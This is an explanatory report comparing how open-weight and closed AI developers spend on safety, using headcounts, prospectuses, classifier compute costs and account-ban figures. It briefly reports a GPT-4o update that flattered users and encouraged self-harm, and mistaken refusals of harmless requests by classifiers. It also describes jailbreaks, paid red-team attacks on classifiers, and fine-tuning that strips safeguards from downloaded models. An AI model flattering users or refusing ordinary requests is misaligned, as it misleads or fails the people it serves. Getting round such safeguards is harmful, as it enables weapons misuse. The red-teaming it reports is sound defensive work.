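# Comparing the safety spending of open-weight and closed AI developers

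## Open-weight release, closed release and what a safety budget is

Open-weight developers publish their trained models as files that anyone can download, run and change. Closed developers keep the files on their own machines and sell access through a chat product or a programming interface. Both can test a model for dangerous abilities before release and train it to refuse harmful requests. After release, a closed developer can also monitor how customers use the model, block harmful answers and ban people who break its rules. It may count the staff and computers for that work towards its safety total. An open-weight developer can't do this work for copies that other people run, so the cost never appears in its accounts. Anyone comparing the safety staffs of two such companies therefore has to check first whether they do the same work.

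### Weights, downloads and hosted services

The core of a language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), for example, describes a model with 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at any one step.

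An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it on a desktop computer, a company server or rented machines, without an account and without sending any data to the developer. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed review of the science, mentions models that users adapt to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Changing a downloaded model so that its safeguards stop working is usually called tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned to remove safeguards.

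The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and runs the model on its own machines. Customers send questions and receive only the answers, an arrangement called a hosted service. Some hosted services let customers fine-tune a model, but the altered version still stays on the developer's machines.

Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to releases that include weights, training data and code without restrictions. "Open source", in the strict sense, means something close to the most open level, and few well-known models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of its training data that the standard definition requires. Mozilla campaigns for openness, so it had no motive to find this. For safety costs, though, the missing data matters less than whether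 outsiders have copies of the weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, also treats this as the critical threshold, because the developer no longer has any operational control once it is crossed.

### What a developer gives up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people use the copies they download, revoke access to them, update their safeguards, enforce rules on their use or recall them. The same happens when a studio posts a film as a free download after showing it only in its own cinemas. In the cinemas, the studio could see who came, turn a particular person away, recut a scene before the next showing, enforce an age limit and withdraw the film. It can do none of these things for the downloaded copies, and viewers can recut the scenes themselves.

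On a hosted service, every request passes through the developer's computers. The developer can use software and staff to search this traffic for signs of harmful activity (abuse monitoring), check who its customers are, and warn, restrict or ban accounts that break the rules (account enforcement). A downloaded copy sends nothing back and needs no account. The developer may attach a licence with conditions, but to enforce them it has to learn of violations and find a way to act on them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta, whose licence explicitly ruled out military uses, but whose models were allegedly used in Chinese military projects anyway.

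Two releases by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, show why it matters whether a developer can recall a model. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues, who draw this contrast, put its downloads at more than 3 million a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone install it or delete the old one.

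Some obstacles to misuse remain after an open-weight release. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues judge deters many casual misusers, though not a determined one who finds a copy elsewhere. A developer can also publish the weights with an output classifier, a separate model that checks what the main model produces and blocks harmful content. A business with a reputation to protect may well run the classifier, but anyone else can switch it off. A developer that also offers its open-weight model as a hosted service keeps all five controls for that service's customers only.

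### Who releases openly, and how far behind they are

At the end of 2026, the best-known open-weight developers are Chinese. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) named Alibaba (maker of Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and Meta. The French company Mistral and the chip maker NVIDIA also publish weights. Amazon joined them on 1 December with Ergo, which it presented as a model for customers who want to run one on their own hardware or adapt it to their own data (Amazon, 2026). Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's main GPT series are closed.

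"Open" and "closed" describe releases better than they describe companies. OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss and also sells access to its closed GPT models. Meta released Muse Spark Open shortly after Muse Wonder, a more advanced system that it plans to keep proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). A single figure for Meta's safety staff would therefore cover people working on both kinds of release, and an outsider has no obvious way to split it.

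*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, provides the most recent measure of the capability gap. It uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale and, for each leading open-weight model, finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before publication. The best closed model scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, trailed by 177 days. These lags grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. Raschka counted only publicly available models. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the lag behind the strongest models in existence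 is probably longer.

The gap also depends on the skill. Data that Epoch AI, a research group, published in May put the average lag since January at four months, about the size of the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. For hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that the July estimate had broadly held. On three new test networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a Claude model from June. In Amazon's own tests, Kimi scored 77.9 on one set of coding tasks and Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model, scored 75.2, but on a set of scientific computing tasks Kimi scored 35.7 and Claude 70.2.

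Open-weight models trail closed ones by three to seven months, and that gap matters for any judgement about safety spending. If they trailed by many years, their developers could argue that a release adds almost no marginal risk, which is the risk beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible, and that little safety work is enough. With so short a lag, they need evidence for that argument with each release, because the closed models that reached the same capabilities first came with monitoring and filters that downloaded copies lack.

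### Money, staff and computing power

For comparison, a safety budget is all the money, staff and computing power a developer devotes to lowering the risks of its models. An accountant could convert all three into dollars, but outsiders usually cannot because they see at most one of them, most often a safety headcount (the number of staff someone has counted as working on safety).

The three do not always rise and fall together. For example, a developer can filter its training data, removing dangerous material such as detailed texts on pathogens before the model learns from it. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power later used to train the model. For a training run that cost $100 million, that would be under $1 million of computing and perhaps a handful of engineers, who would barely change a headcount. The method also removed many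 harmless documents, and a budget does not show the resulting loss of quality. Computing power is the hardest of the three to see from outside, because the documents that developers publish with their models often leave out how much they used for filtering, as Casper and colleagues complain.

Suppose a company has thirty people reviewing suspicious conversations and replaces them with a classifier that reads all the conversations. Its safety headcount falls by thirty and its computing bill rises. Neither figure measures whether users are better or worse protected than before.

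Developers also fund safety work outside the company by paying outside testers and offering rewards to people who find flaws. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund for work such as labelling AI-generated media and educating the public, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include protecting society against AI risks. Bengio and colleagues mention both. None of this adds staff to a safety team. It is debatable whether the pledge belongs in OpenAI's safety budget, since the money has not yet been spent and some of it is for other causes.

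### The kinds of work that go by the name of safety

Companies and commentators use "safety" for at least six kinds of work, which call for different people and equipment.

| Kind of work | What it involves | What it mainly uses |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Finding ways to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, and studying how models work inside | Researchers' time, computing power for experiments |
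| Risk testing | Measuring whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Specialists' time, outside testers, computing power |
| Safeguards | Filtering training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, building classifiers | Engineers' time, computing power |
| Abuse handling | Customer checks, abuse monitoring, account enforcement, response to incidents | Reviewers and investigators, computing power for automated checks |
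| Security | Protecting weights and internal systems against theft and intrusion | Hardware, software, secure buildings, security staff |
| Policy | Setting rules for use and release, publishing test results, dealing with regulators | Staff time |

The boundaries of a safety budget are unclear. Zhang divides risk testing alone into automated tests, attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour, and trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. A company might count the staff who run these tests under research, security or policy. For this comparison, it matters more whether a safeguard is part of the model's weights. Refusal training and data filtering shape the weights, so every downloaded copy keeps their effects until someone tampers with it, whereas a classifier works outside the model and protects only where someone runs it.

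Security needs also depend on the kind of release. A closed developer has to guard its weights for as long as they are worth stealing. Bengio and colleagues think that closing the present security gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, and that some measures would take years. A developer that intends to publish a model needs to protect its weights only until release, though it may have other models to guard.

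Dividing safety work by when it happens shows how the two kinds of developer differ. Pre-release safety work happens before anyone outside the developer can use the model. It includes data filtering, safety training, risk testing and the decision whether to release at all, and every developer can do it. Serving-stage safety costs arise while someone runs the model for users, and cover abuse monitoring, account enforcement, classifiers and incident response. For a downloaded copy, this work is done only if whoever runs the copy chooses to pay for it.

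An open-weight developer may employ far fewer safety staff than a closed rival because it has no large service to police. It may also have skimped on tests that its release called for. That would be underinvestment, which means spending less on safety than the risk of the release warrants. Because the standard is the risk rather than rivals' spending, a company can outspend all its rivals and still underinvest. The questions are therefore whether a smaller safety staff reflects neglect or a different cost structure, and what a comparison would have to measure, if not staff size, to be fair to both kinds of developer.

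## What published safety headcounts and budgets count

### The Bloomberg count

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg opinion column of 18 March, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working on AI safety at the leading developers might all fit on a single transatlantic flight, which she called a rough estimate. She thought the investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful models. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's digest of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000.

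According to Mentat, Olson did not define a safety role or disclose how she counted, so her total of 373 may or may not include the people who review suspicious conversations and ban accounts.

The comparison depends on how many of the 373 people handle abuse. If half do, the remaining 187 or so, or 1.7% of the workforce, do the kinds of work that an open-weight developer would also need to staff. If none do, the 3.4% leaves out a whole category of these companies' safety work, but it would be the fairer number to compare with the staff of a company that only publishes weights.

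The average also covers very different companies. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. DeepMind's safety staff are also hard to count because DeepMind is a division of Google. Employees elsewhere in Google may well handle abuse of the Gemini app, and a count of DeepMind's own staff would miss them.

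All four companies make their money mainly from closed models, and the count compares their safety staff with their total workforces. It leaves out DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Mistral and every other developer known mainly for open weights, so it cannot show that such developers employ fewer safety staff, in absolute numbers or as a share of their workforces.

### Estimates of the whole field

Within days, Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a polemical blog post, applied Olson's count of 373 people at four companies to everyone in the AI industry whose job is to prevent catastrophic harm. A 2025 estimate for the whole field, including charities and research institutes as well as companies, was about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two people working half-time on safety count as one), or about three times Olson's figure. Roughly 600 did technical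 work and 500 did policy and other non-technical work.

That estimate also has problems. Its compiler went through the field organisation by organisation and guessed the fraction of staff working on AI safety where only some did. A reader objected that several groups on the list had wider interests, and asked why it included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which also have safety or governance teams. The compiler conceded that some of the guesses may have been too high and agreed to add more of the companies. Guesses that are too high raise the total, while missing companies lower it.

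Even a perfect count of the field would be a poor guide to what developers spend, because many of the people in it work for charities and are not on any developer's payroll. The count does give a sense of scale. If both figures are roughly right, the four companies employed about a third as many safety staff as the whole field had in 2025, although the two counts almost certainly used different definitions.

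### When teams are reorganised

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, a month before Olson's column. The team was sixteen months old, and the company moved its seven members to other posts. Its leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist", a job studying how AI will change the world. Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller* treats this as another case of a company forming a safety team for show and then dissolving it. OpenAI called it a "routine reorganization".

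It is unclear whether the seven were safety staff. Intelligibberish describes their job in one post as ensuring that the company's work benefits humanity, and in the other as making sure that models reliably follow human intent in difficult conditions. The second description is alignment research by any definition, but the first could be policy or communications. If OpenAI had about 200 safety staff, the seven made up 3.5% of them, though a strict count might have excluded them from the start.

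What they did after February matters more. Someone who tested models for deception in January may have been doing the same work in March under another manager. In that case, a count by team name would fall by seven although the work had not changed. Or all seven may have moved to product teams whose managers describe all their work as safe by design, and a count by job description might not change even if their safety work had stopped. An outsider would need to know which tasks stopped to tell these cases apart, and neither OpenAI's description nor the blog's includes that information.

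The same difficulty came up in August 2026 in a dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team, the group responsible for assessing whether models could cause severe harm. Moving such a team changes any count based on the organisation chart, but whether the testing has shrunk depends on how many tests the company still runs, how good they are, and who has the authority to delay a release because of them.

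### Counting publications instead of people

Outsiders may be able to see what safety work produces even when they can't see who does it. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried this approach in January for three companies, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. Finke used a Google language model to estimate from each title the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no. Finke then used a statistical model to estimate how the chance that a publication was about safety had changed over time at each company.

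Anthropic's share had fallen, which surprised Finke most. OpenAI's had risen, and DeepMind's had risen slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that people judging afresh might rank OpenAI equal to Anthropic.

The samples are small for such a conclusion. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying one title would change an average year's share by about 17 percentage points. Finke noted that the confidence intervals, the ranges within which the true shares plausibly lie, overlapped or nearly did. The publications also differ in kind, because a company has different reasons for putting a post on its front page than for listing a paper in an index. Finke thought DeepMind's figure came closest to how researchers actually divided their time. The cross-posted version opens with a warning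 that the study measures something accurately but has a dubious connection to the real question.

Readers raised two objections under Finke's cross-post. One reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which the program had not searched, so Anthropic's safety share would look too low. Finke agreed that a second version should include them. The other objection is harder to address. Laboratories rarely publish the research that makes their leading models more capable, because rivals would use it, but they publish safety work and general science more freely. Finke had supposed that successful results would come out after about six months. The reader replied that most do not, and that only internal data could show what fraction of the work on leading models concerns safety.

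A larger sample would have the same gap, because developers chose not to publish the missing research. Publication counts also favour safety work such as alignment research, where one person may publish several papers a year, over work such as investigating and closing fraudulent accounts, which produces no papers.

The study's main limitation for comparing open-weight and closed developers is its coverage. Finke began with a ranking common among people who work on AI safety, which puts Anthropic at the top, followed by OpenAI and DeepMind, then Mistral, Meta and xAI, with Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba at the bottom. Most of the companies in the lower half are known for open weights. Finke tested only the top three, partly because the others don't keep tidy lists of their publications, so the low ranking of the rest is still based on reputation.

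### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish a prospectus with audited accounts, and false statements in it can lead to lawsuits. A prospectus is therefore a better source on money than a columnist's tally or a company's blog. In the American version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), the company describes itself on the cover as a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic is therefore probably the developer most likely to give investors a figure for safety spending.

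The expense figures that analysts have drawn from the filing contain no such item. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the largest expense is data-centre capacity, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, uses an amended filing from November and puts computing and infrastructure at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year. Sacra warns that this sum covers more than the cost of answering customers' requests.

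Accountants usually separate the cost of revenue, which is what a company spends to deliver its product, from research and development. A classifier that screens customers' conversations could belong under the cost of revenue, since it runs whenever the product does. The salaries of the people who built it could belong under research, and the salaries of the people who wrote the rules it enforces could belong under administration. Two companies could therefore do identical safety work and report it under different headings. The figures in Tully and Sacra do not show which heading Anthropic uses for its safeguards.

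A single line item of $18.8 billion can include a lot of safety spending that isn't shown separately. If 1% of it went to safety experiments, filters and monitoring, that would be $188 million, enough to employ 250 people, more than OpenAI's whole reported safety staff, for the same nine months at $1 million a year each.

Some safety costs reduce revenue instead of appearing as expenses. When Anthropic bans a paying customer for misuse, for example, it loses the income from that customer. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in those nine months, or $1.7–2.3 billion of $33.2 billion. Only part of that sum relates to safety, because customers can break commercial terms without endangering anyone.

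Prospectuses also have a slant. Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concluded that Anthropic, wanting to sound like a normal company, was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company has reason to stress those sacrifices when it addresses the public or a regulator. Auditors check the totals, but they do not decide how much a company tells investors about safety.

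### The Hong Kong prospectuses

MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), two Chinese developers of open-weight models, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI compared the spending reported in their prospectuses with its figures for Anthropic. In the table, "inference" means running a trained model to produce answers.

| Millions of US dollars | Anthropic (all of 2025) | MiniMax (January–September 2025) | Zhipu (January–June 2025) |
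|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Computing for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |

Safety has no row here either. Safety spending is included in the other rows, and an outsider cannot work out how much of each row is for safety, as with Anthropic. Staff numbers by function help little, because both Chinese companies had roughly three-quarters of their employees in research and development, a category that could include many safety researchers or none.

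The inference row is more useful because it indicates how large a service each company had to protect. Anthropic spent about $225 million a month on inference, MiniMax about $4 million and Zhipu $1.5 million. Inference made up 28% of all expenses at Anthropic, 12% at MiniMax and 3% at Zhipu. Costs such as abuse monitoring tend to grow with traffic, so Anthropic, with about 150 times Zhipu's inference bill, would probably have a much larger monitoring bill even if both were equally careful. Inference spending doesn't show whether Zhipu tested its models properly before release. The cost of that testing would mostly fall in the research row. Research made up 59% of Zhipu's spending, compared with 42% of Anthropic's, but there is no indication of how much of it went on safety.

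A headcount can miss people who do safety work every day. MiniMax, for example, outsources content moderation, the review of material that users and models produce, so a count of its staff leaves out the contractors' employees. Spending on moderation contracts is neither computing nor MiniMax's own payroll, so it would most likely fall into Epoch AI's residual "other" category, which also includes advertising and made up 27% of MiniMax's expenses.

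Outsourcing can distort a comparison in either direction. If a closed developer employs 200 moderators and a rival pays a contractor for 200, the first looks far more committed by headcount, although users see no difference. Contractors may be cheaper, less well trained, or better at languages that the developer's own staff don't speak. A fair count would include contractors' hours, which companies seldom publish.

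### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

The clearest public promise about a safety budget was for computing power rather than staff. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over the next four years.

The promise was less generous than it sounds, because it was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, and OpenAI kept buying more. If its total had tripled every year, that fifth would have been only about 2% of the total by July 2025. The wording also left unclear whether the team would get a fifth in each of the four years or a fifth spread over all four, which would be 5% a year.

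The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it was promised and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI continued alignment research in other teams, so its spending on the subject did not fall to zero. But it had not published regular updates on how much of the 20% the team received, and outsiders learned of the shortfall only because people left and talked about it.

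### What to divide by

The share of employees who work on safety depends on total headcount as well as the number of safety staff. If Olson's four companies had hired another thousand salespeople and nobody else, their combined safety share would have dropped from 3.4% to 3.1%.

Over about a year, jobs in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI's analysis of job advertisements. Advertised jobs are not the same as staff, but they indicate where a workforce is growing. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to have 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish. If 200 of them worked on safety and that number stayed the same, the safety share would fall from 4.4% to 2.5%. To keep the share at 4.4%, OpenAI would have to hire about 155 more safety staff, even if the extra salespeople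 created no extra risk.

Published figures for Anthropic's total workforce also differ. Intelligibberish gives approximately 1,500 employees in March 2026. Fortune's profile of Anthropic's chief executive gives about 2,300, up from fewer than 200 in late 2023, and says the company is hiring many salespeople, support engineers and marketing staff. Olson's total leaves 170 safety staff for Anthropic and DeepMind combined. If Anthropic had half of them, they would make up 5.7% of a workforce of 1,500 or 3.7% of one of 2,300.

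Safety's share of spending also depends on which costs are counted. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, but Tully explains that most of the loss came from changes in the paper value of notes that convert into shares. Without those and some other non-cash charges, the company made an operating profit of $1.62 billion. If it had spent $300 million on safety in those six months, that would be 2% of its adjusted operating costs but 0.3% of all the costs included in the reported loss. Epoch AI leaves such changes in value out of its totals, and anyone calculating a safety share from a prospectus should too.

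Research staff would be a better denominator than all staff because they create the models whose risks safety staff are supposed to reduce. But companies define research staff differently, and an engineer who builds a customer's application may count as research at one company and sales at another.

Counting abuse-handling staff as safety staff raises a closed developer's safety share, while the salespeople and support engineers who work on its hosted service lower it. A developer that mostly publishes weights can operate with fewer people in both groups. The published figures don't show which effect is larger, so a 3% share at a closed developer and a 3% share at an open-weight developer could represent quite different amounts of work on the models themselves.

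## What it costs to keep a hosted model safe

A developer that runs its model for customers pays for classifiers to check the traffic, staff to investigate suspicious accounts, and engineers to fix what goes wrong. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the total of these costs. But Anthropic has published how much computing power some of its classifiers use, and both companies' misuse reports give some idea of how much work people still have to do.

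### From a harmful request to a repair

A customer might ask a closed model how to purify a restricted chemical, wording the request to get around the model's training to refuse. This is called a jailbreak. As the model produces its answer, a classifier scores the exchange for signs of harm. The developer pays for the computing power this takes, and because the classifier has to run on every exchange, including the harmless ones, the cost grows with use.

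If the score passes a threshold, the software flags the exchange. Flagging costs almost nothing because it only stores a record, but the threshold determines how much the later steps cost. A low threshold catches more attacks but also sends more harmless exchanges, such as chemistry homework, to review.

A larger, more expensive classifier then reviews the flagged exchange and lets the answer continue or stops it. This also takes computing power, but only for flagged traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long trial of such a system on real traffic to one of Anthropic's Claude models. Of every million exchanges, about 55,000 went to the larger classifier, and the system marked 500 for refusal.

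A customer who is refused an answer can reword the request and try again. To find out whether the account belongs to a student or to someone planning a poisoning, staff may have to read its other conversations. The developer pays for their salaries and search tools. This cost rises with the number of cases that software can't settle, so it grows with use, but unevenly, because one determined group can take up more of an investigator's time than a million ordinary customers. Mistakes can also harm innocent customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which suspected members of a criminal group ran attacks for about three weeks with an access key stolen from another company. Closing the account behind that key would have cut off that company along with the attackers.

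Once the developer is sure enough that a customer is misusing the model, it warns the customer, or suspends or closes the account. Closing an account with software costs very little, but the developer loses the customer's payments and has to deal with any appeal. In serious cases, staff also alert the authorities or other companies. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators try to work out who is behind the misuse and, where relevant, share what they learn with governments and partners. These reports take skilled work, and their number probably depends more on how many serious criminals use the service than on total traffic.

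The last step is repair, in which engineers may add the jailbreak to the classifier's training examples, retrain it, test it and install the new version. Repair takes about the same work for ten thousand customers as for a hundred million, because they all use the copies on the developer's machines.

OpenAI fixed GPT-4o in April 2025 by returning to the previous version, and users did not have to do anything. Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. To fix that model, OpenAI would have paid only to produce a corrected version. Everyone running a copy would have had to download the new version, check that their own software still worked with it and replace the old one, all at their own expense. OpenAI has not published what the GPT-4o reversal cost.

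### Fixed costs and costs that grow with use

A simple formula covers all of these steps:

C = F + cQ

C is the total cost of protecting a hosted service over a period such as a year. F is the fixed cost, which the developer pays however few people use the service, and it includes building and testing classifiers, writing the rules of use and employing investigators. Q is the amount of use, measured, for instance, in requests, and c is the average cost of protecting one request. A developer that publishes weights and runs no service pays neither the fixed cost nor the per-request cost, though it may still pay to monitor its own models during development, as a closed developer does.

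The cost per request can be split further:

c = s + ea + hw

Here *s* is the cost of the first check, which every request gets. A share *e* of requests goes on to automated review, and each review costs *a*. A share *h* reaches a person, whose time costs *w* per case.

A hypothetical example shows how much h matters. If a request costs one cent to serve and a human review costs $5, having people read every refused exchange, at 500 per million requests, would add a quarter of a cent to the average request, or 25% of serving costs. If only one request in 50,000 reached a person, reviews would add 1%. A developer with many customers therefore has a strong reason to let software handle nearly all cases, which reduces both its safety spending and its safety headcount.

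Fixed safety costs are a larger share of serving costs for small services. If fixed costs are $10 million a year and variable costs are 1% of serving costs, a service that costs $1 billion a year to run needs $20 million for safety, or 2% of its serving costs. A service that costs $20 million a year to run needs $10.2 million, or 51%. Comparing these percentages would make the smaller service's developer look about 25 times as committed to safety, although the safeguards are identical.

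F is also less fixed than the formula suggests, because attackers keep looking for new jailbreaks. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. It also cited some evidence that breaking safeguards was becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. A developer that paid for F once and then stopped would have weaker protection each year, even if it gained no customers.

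### What classifiers cost

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's first detailed figures in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on examples that a language model had written from lists of permitted and forbidden subjects. They invited 405 people to try to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across their test questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it. At an assumed $100 an hour, their time would be worth $472,000, all of which counts toward F.

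An improved version of the classifiers was expensive to run, adding 23.7% to the model's computing cost. It also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

By January 2026 the cost of running safety classifiers had fallen sharply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the classifiers were "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the newest system would add roughly 1% if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0, one of the company's larger models at the time. On $1 billion of serving costs, overheads of 24%, 5% and 1% are $240 million, $50 million and $10 million.

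These percentages are not strictly comparable. Amodei's figure is a share of the total cost, including classifiers, whereas the other two are additions to the cost of the model alone, though at 5% this makes little difference. The choice of model matters more, because a classifier that adds 1% to the cost of one model would add 5% to the cost of another that takes a fifth as much computing power to run. This may partly explain why Amodei's figure, which was for "some models", is higher than 1%.

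All three figures also cover only some of the risks. Amodei was writing about classifiers that block help with biological weapons, Sharma and colleagues measured overhead using rules against chemical weapons, and the newest system covers biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic has not published comparable overheads for classifiers that detect cyberattacks, fraud or child abuse material, so the total overhead of its classifiers is probably higher than 1%.

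Most of the later savings came from running a large classifier less often. Cunningham and colleagues first tried a design in which a small classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one that used three times as much compute. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, this design uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first check accounts for 77% of that. The researchers then replaced the small classifier with a probe, which does a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces while writing its answer. Anthropic had found in 2025 that such probes could match the performance of a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model while adding almost no compute.

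For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Using a probe for the first check therefore adds almost no computation. With 5.5% of traffic going to the larger classifier, the whole system uses about 0.055 units per exchange, roughly an eighth of the earlier 0.43.

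Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack each design. The table gives computing costs relative to a system of the 2025 type.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers (2025 type) | 100 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 |
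| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The cheapest design also did best against attackers, so a better classifier can lower spending without lowering protection. A developer with $1 billion of serving costs that cut its overhead from 24% to 1% would spend $230 million less on safety and rank far lower by expenditure. Its customers would also face fewer mistaken refusals. Anthropic reports that the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, or 500 in a million, whereas the 2025 classifiers added about 3,800 refusals per million. Neither figure appears in a safety budget, because the burden of mistaken refusals falls on customers rather than the developer.

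The evidence that the new system costs less is stronger than the evidence that it protects better. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness. At the older system's rate, they would have expected to find between three and four, but would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The two systems also protected different models, and the test questions changed. Still, the new system is unlikely to be much worse. Testers found four jailbreaks that drew detailed answers to every test question from a model behind the older classifiers, but no such jailbreak against the new ones.

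### Bans, appeals and investigations

Published figures for account enforcement are in accounts, not dollars. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), or about 63,000 a day, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). Software must be making nearly all of these decisions, since one minute of human attention per ban would have kept about 200 people busy full-time for the half-year. Bans rose almost eightfold, but the cost of enforcement need not have risen nearly as much. If most of the new bans hit accounts that fraudsters had opened automatically, closing them automatically would have been cheap.

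Appeals may take more staff. Banned users filed 398,000 in those six months, and Anthropic reversed its decision in 42,000 cases, or about 11%. At ten minutes each, the appeals would have needed around 70 full-time reviewers, about two-fifths of the roughly 170 safety staff that Olson's count leaves for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. If software decides most appeals, there could be almost no reviewers. Anthropic has not published how many people do this work, whether it employs them directly or what they cost.

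The ban total is also a poor measure of how much harm was prevented, because it includes bans for breaching Anthropic's terms of service and its rules on where customers may live, as well as bans for harmful use. Someone who signs up from an unsupported country counts the same as someone who asks for help with a weapon.

Serious cases are much rarer. Anthropic studied cyberattacks using 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. It had found the accounts through automated safeguards and human investigations, and it summarized the activity on each. If each account took one person a working day, the 832 would have occupied about four people for a year, while most of the millions of other bans may have taken no human time.

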